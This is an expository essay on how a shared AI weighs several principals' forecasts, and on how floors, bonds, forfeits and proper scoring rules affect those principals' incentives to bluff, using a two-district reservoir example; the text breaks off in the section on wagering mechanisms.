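# Bonds, slashing and capped exposure as remedies for reckless claims by principals with guaranteed influence over an AI

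## How a shared AI weighs its principals, and what a guaranteed floor changes

A shared AI acts for several people or organisations at once, called its principals. Principals can disagree about what they want and about what is likely to happen, so the AI needs a rule for how much each one counts. One such rule gives more influence over time to the principals whose predictions come true. Under that rule, a principal who predicts badly can lose nearly all influence, so the principals may agree in advance on a floor, a guaranteed minimum of influence that each keeps however badly it predicts. But a principal already at the floor has little left to lose, and may make overconfident predictions at the others' expense.

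One candidate remedy is a bond, an asset that a principal posts and loses under stated conditions. Slashing is the automatic form, in which a rule takes the posted stake once a fault is proved. The designers can also cap a principal's exposure, which is the most that its predictions can change the AI's decision, or impose probation by withholding influence above the floor for a time after a large error. Literature searches found no study that tests any of these remedies on principals with a floor in a shared AI. The evidence is indirect and comes from forecasting theory, contract economics, recommender systems, blockchains and public institutions. Applying it to a shared AI requires care, because the organiser in those settings can often exclude a bad participant, which a floor forbids.

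AI agents commonly have more than one principal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how autonomous AI systems fail, lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties who may all have a claim on one agent's behaviour, and treats whose interests come first as partly a governance question. Some designs make the weighing explicit. In *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026), an AI maximises a joint objective for a client and a wealth manager. Legal and mandate requirements first rule out some options, and a weight then sets where each decision falls between a client-first and a manager-first programme.

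The running example is a simpler case in which two water districts, A and B, share an AI that manages a reservoir. District A irrigates farms and wants the reservoir full by summer. District B lies below the dam and wants spare room for floods. Each week both districts give the AI a probability that inflow will be high. This is a claim, meaning a probability or forecast that a principal gives the AI and that the AI uses in deciding. The AI maximises a weighted sum of the districts' expected utilities, with weights that add to 1. A district's expected utility is the average value to it of the possible outcomes, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability. District A has a weight of 0.10 and a floor of 0.10, and B has a weight of 0.90. All figures for the reservoir are illustrative.

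### Why the weights move when principals disagree

A shared AI can give each principal's utility a fixed weight. The economist John Harsanyi gave this design its theoretical basis by showing that, when the principals share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy (one that nobody can improve for one principal without making another worse off) maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that this no longer holds when beliefs differ.

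Their example has two people, Alice and Bob, and a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An even split gives each of them 20. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob, going by his own beliefs, also expects 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

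No fixed weights produce this bet. If Alice's weight is r, the robot compares 30r for giving her the whole cake, 20 for splitting it, and 30(1 − r) for giving it all to Bob. None of these values depends on the colour. The robot splits the cake when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Alice when r is above 2/3, and gives it all to Bob when r is below 1/3. If two actions tie, the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one of the two people would still expect no more than 20.

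The robot does carry out the bet if it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it sees. If both weights start at 0.5, a red cake changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, which rescale to 0.90 and 0.10. Alice's weight is now above 2/3, so she gets the cake. Any starting weight for her between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same policy.

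Critch and Russell's main theorem generalises the step. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, it always picks the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations so far) × E₁(U₁) + w₂ × P₂(observations so far) × E₂(U₂)

Here P₁ is the probability that the first principal's original beliefs assigned to the AI's observations, given its actions, and E₁(U₁) is that principal's expected utility under its own beliefs. The second principal's terms are defined the same way, and the result extends to any number of principals.

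The proof uses an imaginary coin. Before the AI has observed anything, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities. This is because the AI can randomise between policies, so the attainable pairs of expected utilities form a convex shape, and every point on its outer edge maximises a weighted sum. Suppose a single agent faces a coin that lands heads with probability w₁. On heads, the world works as the first principal believes and only the first principal's utility counts; on tails, the same goes for the second. This agent's expected utility equals the weighted sum, so its best policy is also Pareto-optimal for the two principals. The agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin fell. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the probability of each side by how well that side predicted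 the observations. The revised probabilities act as the effective weights, which therefore shift as the plan unfolds, although the starting weights stay constant. If the two principals hold the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and cancel out, so the effective weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

In the reservoir example, a claim therefore has two effects. The AI uses A's claim to work out which release of water would serve A, and at the end of the week it multiplies A's weight by the probability A gave to the inflow that occurred. The theorem does not strictly cover these weekly claims. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's beliefs when they create the AI, and that all later predictions follow from those beliefs. The districts instead state a new number each week, which may not be sincere. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier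 version of the same work, Critch (2017) lists the incentive to misreport beliefs as an unsolved problem.

### How a weight collapses

Repeated multiplication quickly shrinks the weight of a principal who is only moderately wrong. Suppose the true probability of high inflow is 0.7 every week, B claims 0.7 and A claims 0.4. In a week of high inflow, the ratio of A's weight to B's is multiplied by 0.4/0.7, so it falls to 57% of its previous value. In a week of low inflow it doubles, since A gave that outcome 0.6 and B gave it 0.3. High weeks are more common, and on a geometric average the ratio shrinks by about 17% a week. After a year, A's weight has typically gone from 0.10 to less than 0.00001. Only relative accuracy matters, so if B had also claimed 0.4 throughout, both weights would have stayed where they started.

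Economists have found the same process in markets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich*, showed that in any Pareto-optimal allocation, beliefs and discount factors (how much consumers value the future relative to the present) entirely determine which consumers survive. Traders with worse beliefs keep making bets they expect to win, and gradually lose their wealth to the others. The result can fail in incomplete markets, where traders cannot bet on everything they disagree about.

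Pareto optimality does not protect the losing side. Critch points out that a policy of serving one player and ignoring the other is Pareto-optimal, though two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. Each party will compare the deal with its best alternative, and may do so again later. Critch and Russell say that the contracts they propose for settling bets help negotiation only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets have settled. A district with a weight of 0.00001 has very little reason to stay. If it can withdraw its water or money, a floor protects B's interest in the arrangement as well as A's.

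Bets of this kind may also not deserve full respect. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2018), in *A case for incomplete markets*, argue that the usual case for unrestricted trade is weaker when people trade only because their beliefs differ, and they explore the social benefits that restrictions might bring. In the cake example, Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, but they cannot both be right. One of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while the even split gives them 40 between them. An onlooker who thought the two colours equally likely would expect the bet to give each of them 15. A floor limits how much of its influence a principal can bet away, so the argument for incomplete markets is also an argument for floors, at least where the disagreement rests on error.

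Finally, the less accurate principal may later become the more accurate one. Suppose the climate shifts after the bad year and the true probability of high inflow becomes 0.4, so A's unchanged claim is now correct. A's weight then takes roughly another 50 weeks to return to 0.10, and for most of that time the AI gives almost no weight to the better-informed district.

However, a floor can leave the principals worse off by their own estimates. If the robot had to keep both Alice's and Bob's weights at 0.40 or above, a red cake would leave Alice with a weight of only 0.60, so the robot would split the cake. Each of them would then expect 20 at the outset, instead of the 27 the bet offered. A floor of 0.10 would leave that bet unchanged. The size of the loss depends on how high the floor is and how strongly the principals disagree.

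### Two kinds of floor

Exact rules for a floor come from prediction with expert advice, a branch of machine learning in which a program combines several experts' forecasts and reweights the experts as outcomes arrive. The standard update multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that falls exponentially with that expert's loss. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, note that this update is Bayes' rule when the loss is logarithmic and the learning rate is one. Logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the outcome, so the update multiplies the expert's old weight by that probability. Critch and Russell derive the same multiplication for principals, so floors designed for experts can also be applied to principals.

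Researchers built these floors for settings where the best forecaster changes. Bousquet and Warmuth ran an experiment on artificial data with 20,000 experts and 1,400 rounds, where three good experts took turns being the best, switching every 200 rounds. The standard update came to favor the first good expert and kept favoring it after the best expert changed. Another version blended the updated weights with equal weights after every round. Its losses rose briefly at each change, then returned to the best available rate.

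A *truncating floor* leaves the weights alone until one falls below the minimum, then raises that weight to the minimum. It corresponds to the projection update, which goes back to Herbster and Warmuth's *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (2001). In the notation of Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues' *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012), the minimum is a/d, where d is the number of principals and a is between 0 and 1. After the ordinary update, the AI moves to the nearest set of weights in which everyone has at least a/d. Because nearness is measured by relative entropy, this raises the low weight to the minimum and scales the others down in proportion. Lu and Zhang's *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) reaches the same rule by restricting the update to a "clipped simplex", the set of weightings in which every weight is at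 least the minimum.

A *mixing floor* blends every updated weight with a fixed equal share, whether or not the weight is low. It is the fixed-share update, which Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced:

new weight = a/d + (1 − a) × updated weight

The number a is now the sharing rate. Even a principal whose updated weight is zero keeps a/d, so with two districts a floor of 0.10 requires a = 0.20. (Some versions, including the one in Lu and Zhang, pass each expert's shared portion only to the other experts. The rate then has a different value for the same floor.)

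The two floors lead to quite different results in a week when A starts at 0.10, B claims 0.60, and inflow turns out high.

| A's claim | A's new weight, no floor | Truncating floor | Mixing floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.100 | 0.107 |
| 0.20 | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.129 |
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| 0.90 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.214 |

Under the truncating floor, every claim from 0.05 to 0.60 leaves A with the same weight. Under the mixing floor, a worse claim always leaves A with less weight, but every difference is four-fifths as large as with no floor.

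The mixing floor also raises A's share even when both districts predict equally well. Because the rule blends in equal shares every week, A's share goes from 0.10 to 0.18 in one week and to 0.244 in the next, and continues toward 0.50. Districts that meant 0.10 to be A's lasting share would not want this. They could blend in the agreed shares of 0.10 and 0.90 instead, but with the same sharing rate A's guaranteed minimum would then be only 0.02.

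Both rules start the next week from the weight that the floor has already raised, so part of the record is lost. Without a floor, a claim of 0.20 in the week above would lower A's weight to 0.036, and later weeks would build on that figure. This weight without a floor is A's unprotected weight. The truncating floor returns A to 0.10, and the next week begins as if the error had not happened. An AI could track the unprotected weight separately, but neither rule does.

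The choice between the two updates hardly matters for their original purpose. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove essentially equivalent bounds for both on regret, the amount by which the program's losses exceed those of a changing sequence of good experts. The floors in that work are also tiny. Bousquet and Warmuth set the best sharing rate at the number of changes divided by one less than the number of rounds, which in their experiment is 6/1,399, or about 0.004. By the same formula, a sharing rate of 0.20 would suit a reservoir where the better-informed district changed about every five weeks. Such frequent changes seem implausible for most rivers, so a floor of 0.10 is hard to defend as a forecasting device. It has to be justified mainly by the need to keep both districts in the arrangement.

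The experts in these models also have nothing to gain from a high weight. The regret bounds hold for any sequence of losses, whether or not the experts' forecasts were sincere. District A does have something to gain, because its weight helps determine how much water the AI stores for its farms.

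## Reckless claims and the incentive to make them

Critch and Russell propose, as future work, that principals might share information in exchange for adjustments to their weights. But a principal that gains weight for good claims may shape its claims to gain more. A floor on its weight limits how much it can lose by doing so.

### Four ways to produce the same miss

Suppose district A claims a 0.90 chance of high inflow, and the week turns out dry. A may have lied, claiming high inflow to get something out of the AI when its gauges pointed to a dry week. Or it may have made a reckless claim, meaning one stated with more confidence than its own evidence supports, by picking a high number without running a forecast because it would lose little by being wrong. It may have made an honest error, if its engineers believed 0.90 was right because of a faulty snow sensor. Or it may have had bad luck,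 since even a forecaster whose 0.90 claims are sound misses one time in ten.

The AI receives the same number and observes the same outcome in all four cases, so it multiplies A's weight by 0.10 each time before rescaling. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) models part of what the AI cannot see. Each expert forms a private belief and then reports a prediction that may differ from it, so the expert has one loss for the report and another for the belief. The losses differ if the expert lies, but are equal after an honest error or bad luck. A reckless claim is harder to classify, because a principal can convince itself of a number that its evidence does not support, and the model has no separate term for evidence. The bluffs calculated below are clearer, because A knows that its evidence supports 0.50 but claims 0.99.

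A long record can separate bad luck from other causes of false claims. If A assigns a probability of 0.90 to each of 100 claims and only 60 come true, luck is a poor explanation. But we can't tell from the record alone whether A lied, guessed or relied on a broken sensor. In Meloso's laboratory experiment on forecasting and reputation, evaluators behaved much as if accuracy were truthfulness. A rule that penalises every miss has a similar flaw, because it penalises an honest principal for bad luck.

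### How a floor can reward a bluff

In economics, moral hazard occurs when protection from a loss makes someone less careful to avoid it. The argument that a floor creates moral hazard assumes that A wants more weight, that a bolder claim raises A's weight further when it comes true, and that the floor absorbs some of the fall when the claim fails. It also assumes that the AI cannot see A's evidence and so gives a lucky bluff the same credit as a well-founded claim, and that no penalty outside the weights is large enough to cancel the gain. If all of this holds, A expects to gain from claiming more than it knows.

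The premise about the floor depends on which kind of floor the districts chose. Suppose both districts believe that high inflow is a coin flip, and B says so. A starts with a weight of 0.10. If A also claims 0.50, the ordinary update leaves both weights where they were. If A claims 0.99 and inflow is high, its weight becomes

(0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.50) = 0.180

If inflow is low, the same formula with 0.01 in place of 0.99 gives 0.002. The table adds the two floors, with a sharing rate of 0.20 for the mixing floor.

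| | Honest claim of 0.50 | Claim of 0.99, hit | Claim of 0.99, miss | Claim of 0.99, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.002 | 0.091 |
| Truncating floor | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
| Mixing floor | 0.180 | 0.244 | 0.102 | 0.173 |

Without a floor, A's bluff has an even chance of gaining 0.080 of weight or losing 0.098, so A should not bluff. The truncating floor cancels the loss and leaves the gain, so the bluff gains A 0.040 on average. The mixing floor multiplies every figure in the top row by 0.8 and adds 0.1. Any claim that lowers A's expected weight without a floor therefore still lowers it with the mixing floor, though by less. For this bluff, the average loss shrinks from 0.009 to 0.007.

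Both floors guarantee A the same minimum of 0.10, but one rewards the bluff and the other penalises it. The shape of the floor therefore affects the incentive to bluff even before the districts add any bond, cap or probation. The mixing floor's drift toward equal shares is still a drawback.

Under the truncating floor, the best bluff can be a claim that both districts think is probably false. Suppose both believe that the chance of high inflow is 0.10, and B says so. If A claims 0.99, it will probably be wrong, and its weight will stay at 0.10. But if inflow is high, A's weight jumps to 0.524, because B gave that outcome so little probability. A's expected weight is therefore 0.142. If A instead exaggerated in the likely direction by claiming 0.01, its expected weight would be only 0.108.

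A is also tempted to bluff when its weight is somewhat above the floor. After one successful bluff, A has a weight of 0.180. A miss would now lower that weight, but to no less than 0.10. On a coin flip, claiming certainty raises A's expected weight for the following week as long as its current weight is below 0.25. After two successful bluffs in a row, A's weight is about 0.30, and honesty becomes the better choice.

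These figures leave out the claim's effect on this week's water. A false claim can lead the AI to choose a release that serves A badly. With a weight of 0.10, though, A's claim will often not change the release, and then it does A no harm this week. When the claim does change the release, A may gain, which gives it another reason to misreport.

### Proper scoring rules and weight updates

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading forecasts under which stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The quadratic rule is a simple example. It charges a forecaster (p − r)², where p is the claim and r is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes that the probability is b expects to pay

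b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The last term does not depend on the claim, so the forecaster minimizes the expected charge by claiming p = b. If the forecaster's belief is 0.50, claiming 0.99 adds 0.24 to the expected charge.

The absolute rule, which charges the distance between p and r, is not proper. Its expected charge is linear in p, so anyone who thinks one outcome is even slightly more likely does best by claiming 0 or 1.

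Roughgarden and Schrijvers study experts who want to maximize their expected weight in a program that multiplies each weight by a factor depending on the expert's report and the outcome. They prove that honesty is always optimal if and only if this factor is a proper scoring rule. In one of their examples, the factor falls as the absolute error grows. An expert who believes an event has probability 0.49 reports 0, and another who believes it has probability 1 reports 1. The reports tie, although the two beliefs together clearly favour the event.

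Such misreports can lead to larger losses. When experts are honest, the standard deterministic program's absolute loss is at most about twice that of the best expert. With selfish experts and the same update, Roughgarden and Schrijvers construct a case where the program loses four times as much as the best expert would have lost by reporting its true beliefs. Basing the update factor on a proper scoring rule lowers the worst case to about 3.4 times.

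The update in Critch and Russell's theorem appears to fail this test. It multiplies each principal's weight by the probability they gave to the outcome, which equals one minus the absolute error. This factor is linear in the claim, so it should push every principal toward claiming 0 or 1. The honest claim still beat the bluff in the top row of the table because the table counts A's share of the total weight, whereas Roughgarden and Schrijvers count each expert's raw weight before rescaling.

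Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that shares measure influence better than raw weights, since doubling everyone's raw weight changes nobody's influence. They also show that once weights are rescaled into shares, a proper scoring rule is not enough to secure honesty from experts who care about their share. In their example, the program uses the quadratic rule, one expert believes an event has probability 0.50, and at least two others all report 0. If the event happens, every rival loses weight, so a good score in that case brings a larger share. The lone expert therefore gains by reporting more than 0.50.

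The districts face the same pressure once they disagree. Suppose A believes 0.60, B claims 0.50, and there is no floor. A expects a weight of 0.103 if it reports honestly and 0.109 if it claims certainty. The coin-flip calculation made the system without a floor look better than it is because it assumed that the districts agreed. If A looks further ahead, it has a reason to hold back, because a failed claim of certainty reduces its weight to zero and no later multiplication can restore it. Either floor removes that danger. The truncating floor also increases the immediate advantage of claiming certainty over reporting honestly, from 0.006 to 0.039.

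Bayarri and Degroot (1989), in *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, studied an expert who wants the best possible weight after such an update. They found that honesty is always optimal only if the expert values weight according to particular utility functions. In the two-district case, one such function is the logarithm of the odds (A's weight divided by B's), because the update adds A's logarithmic score to it and subtracts B's, and the logarithmic score is proper. A principal with this utility function would treat a weight of zero as infinitely bad. A floor prevents the weight from reaching zero, so it removes the fear that would keep such a principal honest.

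#### Updates that make honesty optimal

Freeman and colleagues found an update that does make honesty optimal for experts who care about their share in the next round. They derived it from wagering mechanisms, in which forecasters stake money on being more accurate than one another. The rule is

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own loss − weighted average loss))

where η is a step size of at most 0.5. The new weight is a straight line in the expert's own loss. If the loss is proper, the claim that minimises expected loss also maximises expected weight, whatever the others report.

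Encouraging honest forecasts seems to reduce this update's accuracy very little. Freeman and colleagues ran it on forecasts from a public contest covering 267 American football games a season, and it performed almost identically to a standard update of similar form. But both updates used the same recorded forecasts, so the test could not show whether people would forecast more honestly under the new rule.

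With a truncating floor, A can still gain by bluffing under this update. In the coin-flip week, with quadratic loss and η at 0.5, a claim of 0.99 gives A an expected weight of 0.089 without a floor. The truncating floor raises this to 0.106, against 0.100 for honesty, so bluffing gains A about 0.006, compared with 0.040 under the earlier update. No change of update can remove this gain entirely. If an honest claim would leave A at the floor for certain, any other claim with some chance of raising A's weight must do better on average, because no claim can take the weight below the floor.

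Blending in equal shares does less harm. Freeman and colleagues do this when the program sees only one expert's forecast per round, and they point out that it doesn't change incentives because no expert can alter the equal part. However, their program updates the unblended weights, while the mixing floor starts each week from the blended ones. Their argument therefore applies to the mixing floor within a single week, but does not establish what a district should do over a whole season.

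An expert who looks further ahead can still gain by misreporting under their main update, though only by a negligible amount in the cases they examined. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, removed this incentive with random strikes. Before each forecast, the program redraws the strikes for all past rounds. For each round, it picks one expert at random and gives that expert a strike with probability 1/2 plus a quarter of the expert's loss in that round. The expert with the fewest strikes makes the forecast. A report can affect only the chance of a strike for its own round, and a proper loss makes that chance smallest for an honest report, so honesty gives an expert the best chance of being chosen in any later round.

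The proof assumes that experts regard the rounds as independent. Reservoir inflow may not fit this assumption, since a deep snowpack can raise the chance of high inflow for many weeks. The mechanism also sets no minimum chance of selection, so a poor forecaster's chance can fall very low.

### When a principal cares about the decision itself

A district may care more about this week's release than about its future weight. People whose ratings help train an AI can have a similar motive if they want it to favour their own views.

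Suppose that holding water back is worth 10 to A if inflow is low and nothing if it is high. Releasing water is worth 2 to B if inflow is high and nothing if it is low. Both districts still believe that inflow is a coin flip. If both report that belief, the AI values holding at 0.10 × 0.50 × 10 = 0.50 and releasing at 0.90 × 0.50 × 2 = 0.90, so it releases the water. If A instead claims a 0.01 chance of high inflow, the value of holding rises to 0.10 × 0.99 × 10 = 0.99, and the AI holds the water. Under the districts' true beliefs, A's expected gain from the false claim is 5 and B's expected loss is 1.

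Without a floor, A can do this only until its first miss, which cuts its weight to 0.002, so its claims then have almost no effect. With a floor of 0.10, A can do it every week. The mixing floor is no better than the truncating floor here, since both always leave A enough weight to change the release. The mixing floor's advantage in the earlier table applies only to a principal who bluffs to gain weight.

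Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, designed payments for forecasters who have a stake in the decisions their forecasts inform. In his example, a mayor must choose between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony, and will choose the hall if rain is likely enough. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and profits if the mayor books it. An ordinary proper scoring rule fails because the forecaster can overstate the chance of rain, accepting a slightly lower score to win the booking. Boutilier's compensation rule pays an ordinary proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision, so the forecaster ends up with only the proper score. He proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal in this setting has this form.

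A shared AI already has some of the information that such a rule needs, because it must know how much A values each outcome in order to serve A. Boutilier shows that the incentive to misreport is limited even if that knowledge is imperfect. If an estimate places each of the forecaster's values within a range of width δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ from a false report.

The deduction is more troublesome because District A joined the arrangement to benefit from the AI's decisions, and it has little reason to stay if a rule takes that benefit away. The AI could return the money through a higher basic payment, but that payment may have to be as large as the greatest difference any decision could make to a forecaster, to ensure that the forecaster never prefers to stay silent. Someone would have to fund it, presumably B in the reservoir example. Boutilier advises decision makers to use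 forecasters whose interests are small or agree with their own, unless they can compel someone to forecast. The districts cannot follow this advice, because their large stakes in the water are the reason they are principals.

Boutilier also argues that misreports do limited damage to the decision maker. The temptation to misreport is greatest where the decision maker is nearly indifferent between two options, so a wrong choice does it little harm. This argument is less reassuring when the decision maker serves several principals. The AI can be indifferent between holding and releasing because A's gain balances B's loss, even though the choice matters to B.

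Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider a decision maker who does not know what stakes the forecasters have in the decision. In their example, a city asks experts about the risk of extreme weather before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some experts have ties to construction firms, while others own property that a barrier would make less valuable. The city can pay the experts for accuracy, but no finite budget guarantees an undistorted decision if the decision depends on their reports.

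The quadratic rule shows why. Suppose the rule charges A an expected k(p − b)² for claiming p when it believes b, and each unit of movement away from b is worth c to A through its effect on the decision. The charge is almost zero for small movements, while the benefit grows at a steady rate, so A does best by moving its claim by c/(2k). Doubling the payments halves this distortion, but no finite k eliminates it.

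If the city spends in proportion to the experts' average report, the worst-case distortion of its spending grows with the size of the stakes relative to the budget and with the square of how strongly spending responds to the average. The distortion falls as the number of experts rises, so having only two districts is unfavourable. Wüthrich and colleagues find that a large enough budget can stop manipulation completely when the stake is a bribe from a rational outsider, because bribery then costs more than it brings in. This does not help with A, whose stake comes from its own farms.

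### Sincerity and reputation

These calculations assume that a principal bluffs whenever bluffing pays, but Meloso found that a large fraction of reports in the experiment were truthful even when another report would have served the reporter better. A designer should therefore not assume that every principal at the floor will cheat, though a water district with farms to protect has stronger reasons to misreport than a laboratory participant.

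Sincere claims can also be careless. A district at a truncating floor gains nothing from improving a poor forecast until it becomes better than B's, so it may stop paying for stream gauges. Its staff might still believe every number they submit, but on less and less evidence. An organisation can also gradually come to rely on the forecaster whose numbers suit it, without anyone lying.

The other restraint is reputation. A and B are neighbours, and A may want B's trust in matters unrelated to the reservoir. But wanting a good reputation can also lead people to misreport. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give the example of weather forecasters who announce a 5% chance of rain as 25% because the public dislikes unexpected rain. A forecaster who wants to seem well informed may also move their claims toward what everyone already expects, for fear that listeners will dismiss an extreme claim as noise.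 That fear could discourage A from claiming 0.99, but whatever A claimed instead would not be honest either.

Reputation also depends on detection. If A claims 0.99 on coin flips, B will soon notice, because a sound claim of 0.99 misses only once in a hundred weeks and A will miss about every other week. A claim of 0.70 is much safer for A, and under the truncating floor it still gives A an expected weight of 0.117 after one week, against 0.100 for honesty. If B accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest neighbour and wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one, it needs about 40 weeks of such claims.

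## Bonds: how large a deposit makes honesty pay

A bond gives a principal at the floor something else to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered bonds for officials who may take bribes not to enforce the law. In their two-period model, the official's benefit from a bribe and the government's chance of catching the official are both known. The government deters the bribe through the wages it offers and can recoup the cost by charging an entrance fee.

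Suppose the bribe is worth 10 and the chance of detection is 0.4. If an official who is caught loses the second-period job, that job must pay at least 25 more than the official could earn elsewhere to deter the bribe, because 0.4 × 25 = 10. The government can recover the extra pay by charging 25 for entry. The fee and the extra pay then work together as a bond. Leaving interest aside, an honest official gets the 25 back through the extra pay, while an official who is caught loses it.

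Becker and Stigler also proposed that enforcers join victims in claiming compensation. The districts could apply this idea by paying B whatever A forfeits, which would give B a reason to check A's claims. But B would then profit whenever the gauge reading contradicted A's claim, so B should not run the gauge.

### What the bond has to cover

The same reasoning gives a minimum size for a bond on a claim:

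bond × chance that the claim fails × chance that the rule charges the failure ≥ gain from the claim

If a false claim is worth 10 to A, fails half the time, and costs A the bond in 80% of failures, the bond must be at least 10 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 25. The other 20% of failures go unpunished, perhaps because the rule requires proof of fault and nobody can supply it.

A larger bond can make up for weak enforcement. With a 10% chance of a charge, A would need to post 200, and with a 1% chance, 2,000. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* recounts Gary Becker's 1968 observation that deterrence is cheapest when a tiny chance of detection is combined with an arbitrarily large penalty. But a bond of 2,000 works only if A can post it, and losing it by mistake would ruin an honest district.

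The formula also assumes that A never loses the bond for an honest claim. That is true if A's honest claim is 0.50, which cannot miss badly. But if A's evidence supports 0.90 and A says so, the claim still fails one time in ten. A rule that took the 25 in 80% of those failures would cost A an average of 2 per honest claim. If honest claims can also be charged, the formula should use the amount by which lying raises the chance of failure.

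The bond must match A's gain, which can be much larger than the harm to B. In the earlier example, A's false claim in a coin-flip week made the AI hold the water, so A gained an expected 5 and B lost an expected 1. If the districts count these values in money and the rule charges every failure, the bond must be 10. A rule that only compensated B would take 2 from A when inflow was high, or 1 on average, leaving A with an expected gain of 4.

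### Flat forfeits and graded forfeits

When A bluffs to gain weight, we can measure the required forfeit in weight. In the coin-flip week, with A at a truncating floor of 0.10, a claim of 0.99 gains A 0.080 of weight if inflow is high and loses it nothing if inflow is low. If the rule penalizes every such miss, a forfeit worth about 0.080 of weight cancels the gain. A cannot drop below the floor, so it must forfeit money or water that it values equally.

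A simple rule would charge this amount whenever a district gave the actual outcome a probability below 0.10. Another would charge the gap between the floor and A's unprotected weight for that week. The table gives A's expected weight after subtracting the value of any forfeit.

| A's claim | No forfeit | Flat forfeit of 0.080 | Forfeit equal to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
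| 0.70 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.097 |
| 0.90 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.094 |
| 0.99 | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.091 |

The flat forfeit removes A's gain from claiming 0.99, but A still gains about 0.025 by claiming 0.80. A's best response is to claim 0.90, the highest claim that doesn't risk a charge.

Extending the flat forfeit to every failed claim above 0.50 creates a different problem. Suppose A has real evidence and believes the chance of high inflow is 0.60. An honest claim now gives A an expected 0.079, because A forfeits 0.080 four times in ten. Withholding the evidence and claiming 0.50 gives 0.100, and claiming 0.99 gives 0.116. The forfeit is the same for a modest claim as for an extreme one, so a district willing to risk it does better by exaggerating.

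Charging the gap avoids this because the forfeit grows with the error. If inflow turns out low, A's unprotected weight is 0.043 after a claim of 0.80 and 0.002 after a claim of 0.99, so A forfeits 0.057 or 0.098. It forfeits nothing after a claim of 0.50. In every case, A's weight minus the forfeit equals the weight it would have had without a floor. A therefore has the same incentives as it would without the floor, but keeps its weight of 0.10 in the next decision.

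The gap charge restores the old incentives, including the slight gain a district could make by claiming certainty when it disagreed with its neighbour. The districts can remove that temptation by computing the unprotected weight with the update that Freeman and colleagues designed. If A starts with a weight of 0.10 and believes 0.60 while B claims 0.50, then with quadratic loss and a step size of 0.5, A's expected weight is slightly more than 0.100 if it is honest and 0.093 if it claims certainty. This update also limits the charge, because A's unprotected weight can fall no lower than 0.055 in a single week. A bond worth 0.045 of weight therefore covers the worst case, whereas under the ordinary update A could lose the whole 0.10.

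#### Setting the price and the length of the record

A monetary charge works as intended only if the districts know what weight is worth to A. If they set the price at half its true value, the bluff of 0.99 gives A an expected 0.116 under the ordinary update, and bluffing becomes profitable again. If they set it at double the true value, A does better by withholding modest evidence. With a belief of 0.60, A expects 0.096 from an honest claim and 0.100 from repeating B's number. The price must also reflect how long a change in weight lasts, since a successful bluff can give A extra influence for several weeks.

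The districts must also decide how much of A's record the unprotected weight should reflect. They could reset the weight to 0.10 after each charge, so that A pays for each miss once. Or they could never reset it, and charge A every week for the difference between the floor and the weight its full record would give it. In the earlier example of a year of mistaken claims, A's unprotected weight fell below 0.00001. Without a reset, A would then pay almost the full value of its floor every week, and the guarantee would become little more than a right to buy influence. With a reset, the same mistaken claim of 0.40 against B's 0.70 costs A 0.040 when A's weight starts at the floor and inflow is high.

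Resetting after each charge is closer to what the floor was meant to do. Neither version spares honest error, though.

### Wagers as graded bonds

A wagering mechanism has a similar graded charge built in. Each participant states a probability and posts a stake, and the mechanism redistributes the stakes once the outcome is known. In the weighted-score version, which Nicolas Lambert and colleagues proposed in 2008,

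net payment = own stake × (own score − average score of all participants, weighted by stake)

The score can be any proper scoring rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as one minus the squared error. A participant's claim affects its payment only through its own score. That score also counts towards the average, but this only reduces the score's effect on the payment, so the honest claim still maximises the participant's expected payment. The payments always add to zero, so the mechanism needs no outside money.

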